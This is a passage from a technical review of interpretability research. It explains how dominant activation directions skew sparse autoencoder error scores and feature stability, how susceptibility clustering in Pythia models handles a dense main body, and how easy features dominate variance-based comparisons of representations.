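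Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a related bound for activations without the mean subtracted. If the first token's activation has squared length M and the squared lengths of all the others sum to R, one direction must account for at least M/(M+R) of the total squared length, because the direction of the first token's activation alone accounts for M. When they stopped the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B from changing the first token, the massive activation did not form, the other directions accounted for much more of the total, and the attention sinks disappeared. That model had presumably learned to build its sinks from massive activations, which would explain why the sinks disappeared there but not in the specially trained model.

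### A score that mostly measures PC1

Delisle and Tan studied ten models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They took activations from the middle layer of each model on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. PC1 accounted for between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance in these activations. They then trained TopK SAEs, which rebuilt each activation from at most 64 features. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the activations had dimensions. They usually trained five SAEs per model with different seeds, which set the random starting values and the order of the data.

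The standard score is the share of variance that the SAE fails to rebuild, here called the total error. To split it, let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. The difference between an activation and its rebuilt version has one part along PC1 and another at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. Averaging over tokens and dividing by the total variance gives

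total error = w₁ × (PC1 error) + (1−w₁) × (content error)

The PC1 error is the share of the variance along PC1 that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the content error is the same share for all other directions combined. The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the PC1 error is close to zero. The content error is therefore about 1/(1−w₁) times the total error, where w₁ is PC1's share of the total variance.

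In GPT-2, w₁ is about 0.97, which gives a factor of 1/0.03, or about 33. The more exact share measured on test text, 96.85%, gives a factor of 31.7, which matches the measured ratio. The table shows the results for nine of the models.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total error | Content error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
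| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Qwen's SAEs have the lowest total error of the nine but the highest content error. They still have lower content error than PCA. With 64 components besides PC1, chosen separately for each token, PCA missed 47% of Qwen's content variance.

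### Important features that change with the seed

Researchers often rank SAE features by importance to decide which ones to study. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the SAE's reconstruction of the activation and recording how much worse the model then predicted the next token. They counted a feature as shared between two SAEs if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of some feature in the other SAE.

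Paulo and Belrose (2025) had already found, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. In seven of the ten models, the 50 most important features were shared less often than features in general. In the five worst cases, an average of 43.5 to 48 of those 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

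The cause is that an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many equally good ways. Suppose v is a vector of length 1 along PC1, and the SAE has to rebuild 100v. It could use one feature that points along v, with strength 100. It could also use two features of length 1, each at 60 degrees to v, on opposite sides:

d₊ = 0.5v + 0.87u  and  d₋ = 0.5v − 0.87u

where u is any direction at right angles to v. With strength 100 each, the two features add up to 100v because the parts along u cancel. Both solutions have zero error and stay within the limit of 64 features, so the training loss does not favour either. Another seed may settle on a different direction u′ at right angles to u. Its features then have a cosine of only 0.25 with the first pair, far below 0.7, even though both SAEs rebuild PC1 perfectly.

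This also explains why such features look important. Setting d₊ to zero removes 50 units along v but also leaves −87 units along u uncancelled. Removing both features would leave no error along u. Part of the damage from removing one feature therefore comes from an imbalance that the ablation created.

Real SAEs split PC1 among many more features. Each SAE had 38 to 106 features that pointed partly along PC1 and almost never recurred with another seed. They made up about 1% of the features in use, but in most models they accounted for a far larger share of total importance. Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature perpendicular to PC1, which left the rebuilt PC1 intact. This caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, and 71% as much in Llama-3.1-8B.

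A penalty on the total strength of the active features should favor one solution. In the example, the pair has a total strength of 200, while a single feature along v has 100. Adding such a penalty to GPT-2's SAEs raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in the content error or the number of active features. ReLU SAEs, an older type with such a penalty built in, shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 in every model tested. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones.

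In GPT-2, however, the penalty increased the number of partly aligned features from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE instead of replacing them with one feature along PC1. They still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred with another seed, up from 3%. One possible reason is that real activations contain content as well as PC1. The single feature that incurs the smallest penalty for such an activation points along the whole vector, so the penalty may favour particular mixtures of the two.

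### Setting PC1 aside

Delisle and Tan's main remedy, PC1 bypass, removes each activation's component along PC1 before the activation enters the SAE, then adds it back to the SAE's reconstruction. Restoring the component matters because the language model depends on it. In Qwen, replacing it with its average raised prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4. A simpler option leaves the SAE unchanged and drops PC1-aligned features from the importance ranking, which excludes between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features in use. Both methods greatly increase sharing among the top 50 features in the affected models.

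| Model | All features shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 with bypass | Top 50 without PC1-aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
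| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% |

Only bypass changes what the SAE learns. It lowered the content error by 34% in Qwen, but by less than 5% in every other model. A standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features on PC1 when it reconstructs a token with massive activations, and bypass frees those features to represent content. Bypass also stores one extra number per token, the strength of PC1. When Delisle and Tan reduced the number of active features to 63 to compensate, 99% of the improvement remained in Qwen and 68% to 80% remained in three other models.

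In Qwen, whitening the activations before training lowered the content error by 39%, slightly more than bypass did with the same number of stored values, but the total error rose to 2.4 times its standard value. About three quarters of this error lay along PC1, because undoing the whitening greatly magnifies small errors there. In GPT-2, whitening lowered the content error by less than 2%, and in Gemma-2-2B it raised the content error slightly.

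Norm filtering removes tokens whose activations have very large norms from the training data. In GPT-2, the resulting SAE did slightly better than a standard one on ordinary tokens but failed on the removed tokens. Over all tokens, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance. In Qwen, filtering increased the content error even on ordinary tokens, so it is unreliable even for researchers who plan to ignore the extreme tokens.

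The simplest option is to drop the first token of every text. It works only if the massive activations are mostly there.

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, first token dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

In Pythia-1.4B, about 2.9% of tokens had very long activations, but only about 1.3% of tokens came first in a text, so more than half of the tokens with long activations must have come later. Even in Llama, the result depends on whether the text begins with the special start-of-text token that the model normally receives. Without the start-of-text token, PC1 still held 91% of the variance after Delisle and Tan dropped the first token.

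### Published dictionaries and image models

Many published SAEs are much less affected, because their developers had already normalised the activations or removed extreme tokens. Delisle and Tan compared content error with total error and found a median ratio between 1.02 and 1.05 for Google's Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, and 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope the ratio was 99 on all tokens, but its developers had removed extreme activations before training. Excluding about 0.8% of tokens lowered the ratio at the early and middle layers to about 1.03.

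The ratio also depends on the length of the texts. For a published Pythia-160M SAE, it was 8.1 on passages of 128 tokens and 1.5 on passages of 2,049 tokens, because first tokens are much rarer in long passages and so add less to the variance. Delisle and Tan cut their own training texts to at most 128 tokens, so their ratios for such models may be higher than they would be on long documents.

Massive activations also occur in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as tokens. In one of them, DINOv2-base, PC1 accounted for 96% of the variance across patches, and SAEs had a total error of 1.3% but a content error of 34%. Bypass lowered the content error by only one percentage point and reduced the share of all features that recurred with another seed from 29% to 17%.

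Registers are extra tokens that can hold a vision transformer's massive activations in place of the patch tokens. In a version of DINOv2 trained with registers, PC1 held only 4% of the patch variance and the two errors were nearly equal, so the score reflected the quality of the reconstruction more accurately. The SAE did not reconstruct the patches any better, however, and the content error was 44%.

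### Limits of the correction

Removing PC1 barely helped probes. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers on 20 SAE features to recognise the sentiment, emotion or topic of short texts. In each of eight models, bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Classifiers trained on the full activations did equally well with or without PC1. A probe can give PC1 a weight near zero, so large variance along PC1 doesn't necessarily stop it from using other information.

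Bypass had mixed effects on how easily features can be explained. One language model described each of the 100 most important features, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. In Pythia-1.4B, the AUROC of these predictions rose from 0.55 to 0.73. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and in Gemma-2-2B from 0.80 to 0.76. Llama's PC1-aligned features are active almost only at the start-of-text token, which may make them unusually easy to describe. A feature can therefore score well on this test even if it carries little information about the text.

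In another test, Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five features from the top 50. In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from 0% with the standard ranking to 32% without the PC1-aligned features and 38% with bypass. It stayed at 0% in Pythia-160M and at about 64% in Gemma-2-2B. There was little to correct in the Gemma models because their most important features were already stable. The same was true of the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance and 96% of the top 50 features recurred without any remedy.

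The instability also depends partly on how one measures importance. Setting a feature to zero can create an activation that the model would not normally produce. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active value with another value the same feature had taken elsewhere, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred without bypass and 85% with it. In Pythia-1.4B the rates were 28% and 96%, so changing the ablation method does not by itself remove the instability in every model.

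Most of the disagreement between seeds has other causes. With bypass, still only 44% to 68% of all features recurred, close to the rate without it. The SAEs also still missed 11% to 28% of the content variance. Content error is an average weighted by variance, so entirely omitting a feature that accounts for a thousandth of the content variance can change the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

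## The dense main body in a map of a small model's responses

Outlier dimensions and massive activations dominate an analysis because their values are so large, so rescaling or removing a few directions solves much of the problem. This doesn't help when ordinary points are so numerous that nearly every search starts among them. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) met both problems when they clustered 780,000 vectors from Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They first had to remove a dominant direction, then get past a dense mass of points they call the main body.

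Each vector describes how the parts of the model respond to one token in its context. Its entries are called susceptibilities, and they are not activations.

### What a susceptibility measures

In physics, a material's susceptibility is the strength of its response to a small outside influence, such as a magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied the idea to neural networks. They take one component of a model, such as an attention head, and make many small random changes to its weights while the other weights stay fixed. For each changed version w, they record the rise in the model's average loss over all text, φ(w), and the loss on one particular token, ℓ(w). The token's susceptibility for that component is

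χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

where L(w) is the average loss and Cov is the covariance over all the changed versions.

Suppose four changed versions raise the average loss by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If they raise the loss on the token by 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the susceptibility is −0.025. If they leave the token's loss unchanged, the susceptibility is +0.0125, and if they raise it exactly as much as the average, the susceptibility is zero. A negative value means that damaging the component raises the loss on this token more than the average loss, which suggests that the component helps to predict the token. Baker and colleagues take a positive value as a sign that the component suppresses the token, for example by favouring a different continuation.

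The same covariance also describes how the model responds to a change in the training data. Giving a token slightly more weight in the data favours versions of the model that predict it well, which shifts the average of φ(w). For small changes, this shift is proportional to the covariance, so researchers can estimate it without retraining the model. *Patterning* (2026) uses this relationship in reverse to influence how the induction circuit forms. This circuit is a group of attention heads that continue sequences seen earlier in the text. The method identifies the tokens that most engage the circuit and changes their weight in training.

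Gordon and colleagues measured 32 components of Pythia-14M for each token in context, making each token a point in 32 dimensions. They took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 sources, including computer code, court opinions, emails and generated mathematics problems. Tokens that the model predicts in similar ways should lie close together.

### The related method of clustering gradients

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues had already tried to group tokens by how a model predicts them. They chose 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted with a probability of at least about 90%. For each token they calculated the gradient of the loss, because if a model uses the same mechanism for two tokens, the same weights should matter for both. They then sorted the tokens into 400 clusters by the angles between their gradients.

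A gradient has one entry per weight and describes the loss at exactly the trained weights, while a susceptibility vector has one entry per component and describes a region around those weights. According to Gordon and colleagues, the two methods would be formally related if the loss were nondegenerate, which roughly means that every small change to the weights affected it. In real networks, many small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

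Most of the gradient clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually made for a coherent reason, although one cluster collected predictions of the next number in various sequences. Michaud and colleagues had also removed a bulk by hand, leaving out tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier sequence, partly because these are so common that they might have crowded out other skills. Researchers can remove a bulk this way only if they already know how to recognise it.

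### A response shared by all components

Susceptibilities also have a dominant direction. Baker and colleagues studied a model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. The first principal component (PC1) accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It gave all the heads similar weights and mainly separated word endings from word starts and spaces. PC2 accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but it picked out the heads of the induction circuit in all four copies of the model trained from different random seeds.

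*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) mapped the same model's susceptibilities at several points in training. It used UMAP, which plots high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions and is designed to keep neighbouring points together. The map was long and thin because PC1 accounted for 98.8% of the variance early in training and still accounted for 95.2% at the end.

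By step 9,000 of 50,000, a cluster of spaces that followed other spaces had split off from the main body of the map. By step 17,500 it touched the main body again, because ordinary single spaces had filled the gap. The model still distinguished the two kinds of space, and at the end of training the spaces were arranged roughly by how many others came before them. A group can therefore lose the gap around it while the model still treats it differently. UMAP can distort distances and density, so Wang and colleagues relied only on large-scale features of the map, and Gordon and colleagues used UMAP only for illustration.

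In Pythia-14M, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 71% of the variance. Gordon and colleagues standardise each component across all tokens, then subtract the mean of each token's 32 entries from that token's vector. An example with three tokens and three components shows what the subtraction does.

| Token | Responses | After subtracting the token's own mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 | 0.2, 0, −0.2 |
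| B | −2.8, −3.0, −3.2 | 0.2, 0, −0.2 |
| C | 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 | −0.2, 0, 0.2 |

Before the subtraction, A is close to C and far from B because A and C both have a high overall level. Afterwards, A and B coincide because their responses vary across components in the same way. Gordon and colleagues describe this step as equivalent to removing PC1, which is exactly true only if PC1 gives every component the same weight. Like deleting the top components of word embeddings, the step discards information, and it hides any group that differs from other tokens only in its overall level of response.

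### Searching outwards from one point

Gordon and colleagues then build a graph in which each token is a node linked to its 45 nearest neighbours. Closer neighbours get stronger links, and the distance scale adapts to the local density so that points in sparse regions also have meaningful links.

The search starts from a random node and ranks other nodes by personalised PageRank. This score is the share of time a random walker would spend at each node if it followed the links and jumped back to the start with a probability of 0.001 at every step. An approximation limits the search to roughly 10,000 nodes. The algorithm goes down the ranking, adding one node at a time to a set, and keeps the version of the set with the lowest conductance.

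Conductance measures how much of a set's link strength leads outside it. A node's degree is the total strength of its links. Conductance is the total strength of the links that leave the set, divided by the sum of the degrees of the nodes inside the set or of those outside it, whichever is smaller. Suppose nodes a, b and c form a triangle, d, e and f form another, and a single link joins c to d. All links have strength 1, and the search starts at a.

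| Set | Links leaving | Divisor | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| a, b | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| a, b, c, d | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The search would return the first triangle. A large cloud of even density has no boundary like the one around that triangle. In a square grid, a block of s by s nodes has 4s links leaving it and a degree sum of 4s², so its conductance is 1/s. A bigger block always has lower conductance, so the best set is everything the search has reached. Gordon and colleagues use this pattern to identify the main body.

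| Best set found | Treated as | No longer used as starting points |
|---|---|---|
| More than 99% of the nodes reached | Main body | All nodes reached |
| Fewer than 20 nodes | Isolated point | The starting node |
| Anything else | Cluster | The nodes in the cluster |

The algorithm then picks a new starting node and repeats the search until fewer than 0.1% of the nodes remain as possible starting points. Early searches nearly always start in the main body and each remove thousands of possible starting points, so later searches increasingly start at its edge or outside it. The rejected nodes stay in the graph, and a later search can still pass through them or include them in a cluster. The published procedure sets no upper limit on conductance, so an accepted cluster may not be well separated.

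### 510 clusters

The search found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M. Many separate the different uses of a single token. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same role, such as the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign. Gordon and colleagues checked 30 random members from each of twelve clusters, including some clusters chosen as good examples. In seven of the twelve, more than 90% of the members checked fitted the theme. The share was lowest in a cluster of 5,122 capital letters and capitalised word parts.

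Some clusters are very small. One contains 60 dashes used as separators, or about one point in 13,000. That is 13 times rarer than the group in the opening example, which PCA could not find among 100,000 points.

Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with SAE features, although SAEs have reliability problems of their own. They had no SAEs for Pythia-14M, so they used ones trained on three layers of the larger Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on the final token in at least 80% of the contexts sampled from that cluster. By this test, 259 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Most of the matching features were active in fewer than 5% of contexts from other clusters.

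Some of the 259 matches share the same SAE feature. In the full list, one feature is matched to the variable v after "Let", "usepackage" in LaTeX documents, the D in calls to a function named DSP16, and part of the email addresses at Enron. Both methods respond to these groups, but the SAE feature doesn't clearly distinguish them. Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the match rate, since several SAE features can be active on a token that has only one cluster.

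The researchers repeated the analysis with plain Gaussian noise added to the weights to check that the clusters depend on what the model has learned. The usual method samples weight changes in proportion to how well the changed model still predicts text, so very damaging changes are rare. With plain noise, the components' responses were more alike, and PC1's share of the variance rose from 71% to 87%. The search found only 288 clusters, averaging 567 members instead of 976, and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. How strongly one direction dominates therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it.

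### Fewer clusters in larger models

Larger models presumably learn more patterns, but the same search found fewer clusters in them.

| Model | Clusters | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 | 32 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 | 56 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 | 56 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 | 158 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 | 410 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 | 410 |

Most of the patterns these searches found had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues then measured the conductance of the 510 original clusters in graphs built from the larger models' susceptibilities. It was well below 1 in every model, while random sets of tokens scored about 1. This shows that tokens in the same cluster also tend to be near each other in the larger models, but a score below 1 is a much weaker requirement than a visible gap.

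A larger model can thus contain a group that this search cannot find, although someone who already has a list of the group's members can still check whether they belong together. Gordon and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to sample, that distances become noisier with more components, and that responses to more patterns may blur the clusters. More computing power may help with the sampling, but each run already took up to five days on 16 to 40 high-end GPUs.

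### What the deletion removes

The 510 clusters have 976 members on average, or about 498,000 in total, so at least 36% of the 780,000 points belong to no cluster. The share may be higher because the published procedure lets a point belong to more than one cluster. Gordon and colleagues write that early searches almost always start in the main body, which would be surprising if it held only 36% of the points. Some clusters therefore probably overlap or include points that earlier searches had rejected.

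Setting the main body aside exposes groups at its edge but makes a small group inside it much harder to find. Suppose 60 points form such a group, and about 10,000 points, including those 60, lie close enough that a search from any of them reaches the whole group. If every search from the other points ends in rejection, the algorithm can find the group only when the first starting point it draws from the 10,000 is one of the 60, which has about a 0.6% chance of happening. A group with few links to its surroundings would be easier to find, because fewer searches from outside would reach it.

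Even a search that starts in the right place can fail, because it keeps only the set with the lowest conductance. In a two-dimensional grid, a block of 10,000 nodes has a conductance of 0.01, so the search would keep it over a group of 60 nodes with a conductance of 0.05. In five dimensions, a block of that size is only about six nodes wide and has a conductance of about 0.16, so the search would keep the small group. In real data, the outcome depends on the shape of the main body around the group.

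The minimum cluster size also excludes rare patterns. With a minimum of 20 points in a sample of 780,000, a pattern must account for at least one point in 39,000 to form a cluster. One that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would supply only about eight points. Groups near the minimum are also harder to detect. Every point has at least 45 neighbours, so each member of a group of 20 must have at least 26 links to points outside it, though these may be too weak to matter if the group is very tight. Lowering the minimum would admit smaller groups, but also more chance arrangements of a few points. A larger sample would contain more rare points, but the main body would grow too.

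The search can also miss common patterns. Gordon and colleagues mark a region on their map for full stops at the end of ordinary sentences, but they list no cluster for it in their table, though they do list one for full stops at the end of mathematical statements. Someone who read only the list of clusters might conclude that the model has no particular response to the end of an ordinary sentence.

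### One mass or many overlapping patterns

The main body might be dense because the model treats its tokens alike, or because each token follows a different mixture of patterns. Gordon and colleagues' theory allows for both. It starts from the probability of every possible next token after every context in the training text. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, splits this table into patterns of contexts and patterns of continuations, which they call modes. The susceptibility vector of token y after context x is then

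χ(xy) = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄

Here s_αβ(xy) is how strongly context pattern α and continuation pattern β together account for y following x, χ_αβ is the model's response to that pair, and χ̄ is a constant vector that makes the average zero.

If one pair of patterns accounts for most of a token's probability and the model responds strongly to it, the token clusters with others of the same kind. Tokens that combine several patterns in varying proportions lie between the clusters and can fill the gaps. Gordon and colleagues give an example with three contexts that end in a full stop. One is always followed by a capitalised word, one by a new line, and one by either. The ambiguous context has zero weight on the pattern that distinguishes the other two, so this pattern doesn't pull that context's tokens towards either group.

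The formula also covers patterns the model has not learned. The model's response to these patterns is close to zero, so tokens that differ only in them end up in nearly the same place. No clustering method could separate these tokens, because the difference is absent from the susceptibilities. Noise from estimating each covariance from a few hundred samples could blur the groups further.

There is some evidence for mixtures. Wang and colleagues found that the main body in the 3-million-parameter model had bands of word endings, numbers and repeated sequences with no gaps between them. Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes rather than just one. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, but note that learning might simply be gradual. Wang (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*,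 found that the learning of individual tokens was concentrated in short periods of training, in models with up to 6 billion parameters. That fits less well with a model learning many skills at different times, but it could learn several together. None of this shows how much of Pythia-14M's main body consists of mixtures.

For larger models, Gordon and colleagues propose dictionary learning, the approach behind SAEs. It would let a token belong to several patterns at once, which suits the formula better than assigning each token to a single cluster. It also wouldn't require discarding the main body first.

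Rare patterns could remain hidden. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions about the data, that a dictionary too small to hold every underlying feature approximately recovers the most prevalent ones, and that a larger dictionary adds the next most prevalent. If susceptibilities behave the same way, a dictionary would, as its size increased, separate the common patterns in the main body well before a pattern that occurs in 60 of 780,000 tokens.

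## Easy features and dominant images in comparisons of representations

Some properties of an input dominate a network's activations because they are easy to compute, even when they are no more common or important than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann demonstrated this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They used artificial tasks, so they knew exactly what each network had to compute. They use "feature" to mean a property that a network outputs, not a direction learned by an SAE.

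Lampinen and colleagues' simplest network has four layers and takes 32 binary inputs. The easy feature is the value of one input, the hard feature is whether four other inputs have an odd sum, and the remaining 27 inputs are noise. The network has a separate output for each feature. As described in the opening section, it computed both features perfectly, but the easy one explained over 50% of the variance in the activations just before the output, and the hard one about 5%. The researchers measured these shares by using linear regression to predict the activations from a feature's value and recording how much of the variance the prediction explained. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance due to it kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

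PCA can easily miss the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of one network's activations, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. In their plots, each extra easy feature moved the hard feature one component later, from PC3 with one easy feature to PC6 with four. They were surprised that a single easy feature took up two components. The mean activation probably took up one of them, because all the plotted scores on PC1 have the same sign, which suggests that they did not subtract the mean first. They also tried t-SNE, which plots points in two dimensions and mainly preserves which points are neighbours. It showed the hard feature clearly when there was one easy feature, but not when there were four.

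The network still uses the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues calculated how a feature's presence changes the predicted activation, then added or subtracted that change. For the hard feature, this reversed the network's answers about that feature on every input, and it didn't affect answers about the easy feature unless the change was extremely large. Reversing answers about the hard feature also took a smaller change than reversing answers about the easy one, as expected if the hard feature occupies less variance.

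### Comparing networks by their distances

The same imbalance distorts comparisons between networks. Researchers can't compare two networks' activations unit by unit, because the fifth unit in one has no special relation to the fifth unit in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares distances instead. Researchers give both networks the same inputs and, within each network, measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. They then correlate the two lists of distances.

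Suppose inputs P and Q differ only in the hard feature, P and R differ only in the easy feature, and Q and R differ in both. One network computes both features. Its activation moves by 3 units when the easy feature changes and by 1 unit, in a perpendicular direction, when the hard feature changes. Two other networks compute one feature each, and their activations move by 3 units when that feature changes.

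| Pair of inputs | Distance, both features | Distance, easy only | Distance, hard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| P and R | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Q and R | 3.16 | 3 | 3 |

The distances in the first network have a correlation of 0.998 with those in the easy-only network and −0.44 with those in the hard-only network. If the first network's activation moved by 3 units for each feature, both correlations would be 0.5, although the network would compute the same two features.

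Trained networks behave similarly. In their 2025 perspective paper *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. The hard-only networks did not look particularly similar to each other. When each network was trained on several tasks, networks trained only on hard tasks looked more similar to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs than to other networks trained on the same hard tasks.

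Changing the distance measure did not remove the problem in the 2024 study, where Lampinen and colleagues got similar results with cosine distance and with rank correlation. Another possible remedy is to give each feature in a model an adjustable weight before comparing distances. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) found that this improved the match between models and responses but did not consistently help identify the correct model.

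### Why hard features get less variance

One cause is that a network can represent a hard feature in several non-equivalent ways. An example is XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs, W and X, is 1. Network A could have one unit that is active when at least one input is 1 and another that is active when both are, and subtract the second from the first. Network B could have one unit that is active when only W is 1 and another that is active when only X is, and add them. A third network, with an easier task, could represent W and X separately.

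| Inputs W, X | XOR | Network A | Network B | Easier network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Network A gives the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same activation, while network B does so for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Over the six pairs of inputs, the distances in A and B have a correlation of −0.79, although both networks compute XOR. The distances in each have a correlation of −0.32 with those in the easier network, which doesn't compute XOR. Two networks that perform the same hard task can therefore look less similar to each other than to a network that performs an easier one.

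In both A and B, the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance, but which of the four input patterns occurred explains all of it. Lampinen and colleagues used the same idea to test whether their networks represented parts of the hard feature that the first regression had missed. They predicted the activations from which of the 16 possible patterns the hard feature's four inputs formed, instead of from the feature's value. When the network had learned both features together, this alone did not close the gap.

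Learning order also contributes to the gap, because networks usually learn easy features first and features learned earlier tend to get more variance. Lampinen and colleagues reversed the order by training on the hard feature until the network had mastered it, then adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. When they combined this training order with the regression on all input patterns, the gap disappeared, and the hard feature sometimes had slightly more variance. The two causes together therefore explain most of the difference in these small networks.

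A third influence is how common a feature is. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One of each pair was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks output all four features perfectly, but the rarer ones explained less variance than equally difficult common ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features affect more training updates, so the network learns them earlier. Rarity also lowers the variance directly, as the covariance formula in the opening section shows. If two features shift the activation equally far, one present in half the examples adds nearly three times as much variance as one present in a tenth.

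Easier features do not always get more variance. In images of single objects, residual networks (ResNets), in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, gave more variance to shape than to colour, although colour was easier to learn. Colour got more variance when the images contained other objects that the network had to ignore. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, sometimes gave slightly more variance to the harder feature. In transformers, features generally got more variance if they had to appear earlier in the network's output or had more possible values. These networks were small and trained on synthetic data, so the size of the effect in a large language model remains uncertain.

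Theoretical work gives a reason to expect the opposite for hard tasks. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, start from the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so networks that solve it should be more alike. They prove that if two networks' activations match up to a linear transformation in two adjacent layers, the units the task requires must also match one to one. They also cite evidence that recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, develop more similar dynamics when their task is harder.

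The theorems apply best to networks with few redundant units. In Lampinen and colleagues' simple network, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer are irrelevant to the output, so many different solutions are possible. For a common type of unit, the match that Yamins and Nayebi prove also allows each unit's scale to differ between the two networks. Changing a scale changes the distances, as in the example with P, Q and R, so RSA could still rate the two networks as different.

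### Bias in the network or in the conclusion

Lampinen and colleagues ask in the perspective paper whether "bias" is the right word for these differences in variance. They concede that the differences reflect real properties of the features and affect, for example, how large a change it takes to alter the network's answer. They defend the word because common analyses lead researchers to biased conclusions, whatever one calls the representations. On this view, the error is treating variance as a measure of importance, and a network that gives an easy feature more variance is not necessarily defective.

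The imbalance can still affect systems built on top of the network. In their 2024 study, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a network's activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were good predictors, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. Probes trained without labels can also rely more on prominent features.

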